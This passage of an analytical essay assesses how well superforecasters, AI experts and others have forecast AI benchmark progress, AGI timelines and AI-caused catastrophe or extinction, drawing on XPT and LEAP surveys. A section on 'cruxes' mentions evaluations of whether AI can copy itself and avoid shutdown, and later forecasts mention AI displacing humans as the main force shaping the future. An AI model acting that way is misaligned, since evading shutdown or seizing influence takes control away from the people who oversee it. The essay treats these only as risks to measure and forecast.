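The coding forecast was out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out below the post that the test then had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. Todd's later figure of 53% makes the small number of problems a weaker defence of the forecast. Superforecasters also disagreed widely with one another, and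 a quarter of them had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

Progress on METR's measure overtook forecasters nearly as fast. Panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

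The work forecast is harder to judge. The survey gave panellists a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper, so those who said 4% were predicting that the share would double. A revised version of the paper puts the November 2024 figure between 1.6 and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share grew by about two-fifths, and the panel's forecast was too low only because the starting figure was too low.

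Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees. Overall, he still ranks superforecasters and the public last, AI experts somewhat higher, and the heads of AI companies first, though slightly too optimistic. His ranking is informal. He picked a handful of questions, several because he had answered them himself, and did not calculate a score for each group. The ranking also doesn't fit the METR question very well, since superforecasters were marginally closer than experts on it.

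By 2026 superforecasters no longer always expected slower progress than experts did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters. Superforecasters expected AI to win by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, though many superforecasters doubted that a win would mean much, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

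The forecast has not strictly resolved, because being level doesn't count as winning, but the superforecasters' date looks the best of the three. This is also the one AI question on which superforecasters are arguably the domain experts. Together with the METR forecasts, it suggests that their problem in 2022 was more a lack of knowledge about AI than a fixed habit of expecting slow change.

### Does the skill carry over?

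Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. He says people earn that kind of trust through a good record in the exact field, selection for being right about it, sound arguments, or much greater intelligence, and he thinks superforecasters meet none of these criteria. They have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, and competition for the title is far less demanding than the selection of mathematicians or physicists. The ones he has talked to seemed to him reasonable but not well informed about AI, and they relied on arguments such as the rarity of extinctions caused by new technology.

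Larsen knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about AI's effects outside benchmarks, but doubted that they would have been good. The revenue forecast partly supports his doubt, although it missed by much less than the FrontierMath forecast, while the forecasts about GDP and jobs don't support it.

The record he cites also provides less evidence than it appears to. In the XPT, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. The rapid improvement of language models lay behind all four outcomes. If they therefore amount to one test, the ratio in the experts' favour is closer to 3 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that would come from multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent. A ratio of 3 to 1 is some evidence for the experts, but the next surprise could easily reverse it. The forecasts since 2025 add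 to the evidence, but they too mostly reflect one run of fast progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Others object that benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI does in the world, because test problems tend to be tidy and quick to mark, unlike most work. A forecaster could misjudge every score in the tables above and still correctly predict how slowly companies reorganise or regulators act, and those questions call for broad knowledge that few AI specialists have. This is a fair reason not to assume that superforecasters are as wrong about AI's wider effects as they were about benchmarks.

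Others also underestimated AI progress. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Since experts were also far off, the superforecasters' errors may mainly reflect how hard the period was to predict.

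But one group did predict much of this progress. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior, of whom 73% reported some experience in the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. Todd, who made his forecast some months later and was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group was also close on a test of machine-learning research, somewhat too high on a well-known coding test, and 20 percentage points too low on cybersecurity.

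The group's familiarity with the benchmarks seems to explain its accuracy better than optimism does. Its members had volunteered through social media and a newsletter, which may have attracted optimists, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half was no more accurate than the rest. That familiarity did not extend to company revenue. The group's median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

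## Does a good short-term record show whose long-range AI forecasts to trust?

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree most in their forecasts for the end of the century, which nobody can score yet. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period) or extinction (a population below 5,000). The table gives their median answers from late 2022.

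| AI-caused outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, but their median probability for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. Neither group thought the danger negligible, though. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI.

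*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate moved neither side materially. The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes and working with a dozen mostly anonymous participants. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

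### Is the disagreement about timing?

Superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later than the experts did, but this explains only some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction by 2100. After the tournament, the institute asked both groups to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold difference.

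By 2026 experts and superforecasters no longer disagreed much about when AGI might arrive. LEAP's eighth survey, published in June, defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who gave exactly the experts' answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

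To measure how opinions had changed, the institute repeated a related question it had first asked nine months earlier. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half.

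Superforecasters are not always less worried about AI than experts. In the next survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). So superforecasters do expect AI to do serious harm, but in 2022 they doubted that it would go on to kill billions of people or everyone.

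### Short-term accuracy and fear of AI

The XPT's organisers hoped that early results might show whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. Once 38 questions had resolved, they compared each participant's accuracy with that person's estimates of the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy over the first few years was almost no guide to how worried a participant was about AI.

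The participants' short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to worry more or less, as it would have if the most accurate had mostly been on one side. But the result does not show that short-term skill is useless at long range, because it compares accuracy with opinions, and nobody knows yet which opinions about 2100 are right. Skill might carry over perfectly and still be equally common among the worried and the unworried.

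A modest relationship could also have gone unnoticed. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also weakens the observed correlation, which is roughly the true one multiplied by √r, where r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If r were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.11, too small to detect. r could well be that low here, since many of the questions did little to separate good forecasters from average ones. Expecting fast change also helped accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology, so any link between accuracy and a general expectation of change would have tended to cancel out.

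The short-term questions may have missed what people disagreed about. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. That may be right, and the worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. But someone who sincerely expects AI to be fairly safe until it becomes far more capable would forecast the same way.

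### Why one outcome cannot separate 0.38% from 3%

Waiting until 2100 would not help much in judging whose forecasts were better. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction would score 2 × 0.0038² = 0.00003 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, and the experts' 3% would score 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. That is a difference of about 0.0018, while a single ordinary question can move a score by more than 1.

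Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which group to trust. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters. Reaching 20 to 1 would take more than 110 independent dangers with the same pair of forecasts, none of which occurred. Extinction, after which no one could compare the forecasts, would favour the experts by about 8 to 1.

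The choice of scoring rule matters more for disasters than for everyday questions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recommend a logarithmic score for disasters, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event with forecast probability p occurs. If extinction occurred, the penalty would be 5.6 for the 0.38% forecast and 3.5 for the 3% forecast, whereas their Brier scores would be 1.98 and 1.88. The logarithmic score therefore gives people a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk. But it does little to separate these two forecasts if extinction doesn't occur, because their scores would differ by only 0.027.

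The XPT rewarded participants on its distant questions for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say instead of the outcomes, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Participants who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below even the superforecasters' overall median. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they often knew. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to short-range accuracy, but none yet shows such a link over decades.

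### How far ahead does skill reach?

The best argument for deferring to superforecasters is their record, which held up from year to year. Relying on that record for forecasts about 2100 means assuming that their skill at forecasting months ahead extends to decades ahead.

Superforecasters' accuracy faded slowly as they forecast further ahead, up to about a year. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished GJP analysis of how often people were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did no better than chance, but superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser notes that this would fit a slow decline at longer horizons. The data stop at about a year, so they don't show that the decline beyond that is slow.

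Tetlock was more pessimistic, writing in *Superforecasting* that in his earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller drop than he had expected. By Tetlock's measure of discrimination, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years. Their calibration hardly changed. Accuracy had little room to fall because even the shorter-range forecasts weren't much better than chance.

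Tetlock had also asked experts some 25-year questions in 1988 and 1997, which came due in 2022. He asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) compare how well specialists and generalists distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't. Their measure is the probability that a forecaster rated a random event that happened as more likely than a random one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

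| Questions | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

People can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and specialists did it better than generalists on nuclear proliferation. Treisman, a commentator on the study, suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs particular technology and motives to build a bomb, which a specialist can check, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Nobody knows whether AI risk is more like proliferation or border changes. The proliferation result weakens the idea that good generalists should beat specialists at long range by default, although the generalists in this study were educated professionals, not superforecasters.

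The study is small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI is neither slow-moving nor in a placid period.

The study's nuclear forecasts are closer to the AI question. In 1997 the forecasters gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation specialists said 11% and the others said 18%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 100 years, the specialists said 40% and the others 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing which group had the better record cannot reduce uncertainty about the longer forecast. As in the XPT, the forecasters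 with better scores did not have a distinctive view of the distant future.

Older long-range forecasts are not much help because they don't provide a usable record of success or failure. Muehlhauser searched for collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that most were too vague to check, gave no probabilities or had nothing to be compared with. For example, a 1964 study predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they would have to be. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new review of old forecasts, but the review's method treated every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast that certain antennas would be in place in 1985 therefore counted as 13 years off, because they had been there since 1972.

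### Base rates and worried experts

Another reason to favour superforecasters is their habit of starting from base rates. This works well when people agree on what to count, but for AI they don't. Sceptics tend to start from how slowly the world usually changes and how rarely anything kills most of humanity. Worried experts start from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came. These precedents lead to very different forecasts. GJP's questions tested whether people used base rates sensibly, but seldom whether they could choose between precedents this far apart.

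The probabilities are also unusually small. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 0.38% risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year and a 3% risk about 1 in 2,600. Ordinary tournaments don't test whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect on experts, who already had views on the risk, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would be much larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

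Defenders of the superforecasters add that AI safety experts may have entered the field because they were already worried. The XPT gives this some support, since about 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have long treated AI as a leading danger. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Their forecasts therefore seem to reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of AI.

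LEAP's broader panel of experts was less worried. In 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. Even the higher number is below the 12% from the XPT's experts, who were not asked to assume rapid progress. So the finding that experts think the risk is higher depends partly on which experts are asked. Worried experts are not necessarily biased, though, since people may join a field because its arguments are good. Superforecasters were also selected, based on questions where the status quo usually held.

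The remaining objection is that superforecasters know too little about AI. Their 2022 benchmark forecasts and the way they have since raised their expectations both support this. If learning about AI made them worried, that would be a strong reason to ignore their forecasts about extinction. The institute ran an experiment that came close to testing whether it does.

### What would change their minds?

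In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, talked on video calls and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast "existential catastrophe", which included extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

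The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the larger change was not clearly a result of the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. Ignorance also does not seem to be the main reason superforecasters give low numbers, unless 80 hours is far too little to learn what matters.

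Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift people's estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

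Even the answer to a good crux question may change a forecaster's estimate only a little. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of some warning sign at 20%. If the sign appears, her estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.4%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4%, or 1%, which is her starting estimate. They have to, because if she expected the answer to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should have changed it already.

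In 2022, experts forecast AI test scores better than superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust them more on test scores and perhaps on timelines. This record is less useful for judging forecasts of whether AI will destroy humanity, because the two sides of that debate did not think that test scores, progress in many other AI capabilities, or AI's economic effects in the next few years had much bearing on the question.

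The sceptics and the worried group were closer on the very long run. Both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute is about how quickly more intelligent AI would gain power. A good record on elections or benchmarks isn't a very direct test of judgment about that. The 2030 questions will test a little of it. In the XPT, for example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

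### AI forecasters

The same doubt about transfer applies to the AI systems that have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the old human forecasts used for comparison came from individuals who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems rely on market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teamwork agrees with GJP's experiments. Even if the comparison were fair, the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term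 and rich in data, as Good Judgment points out. Matching superforecasters on them therefore gives no reason to trust a system more than superforecasters on what AI will have done by 2100.
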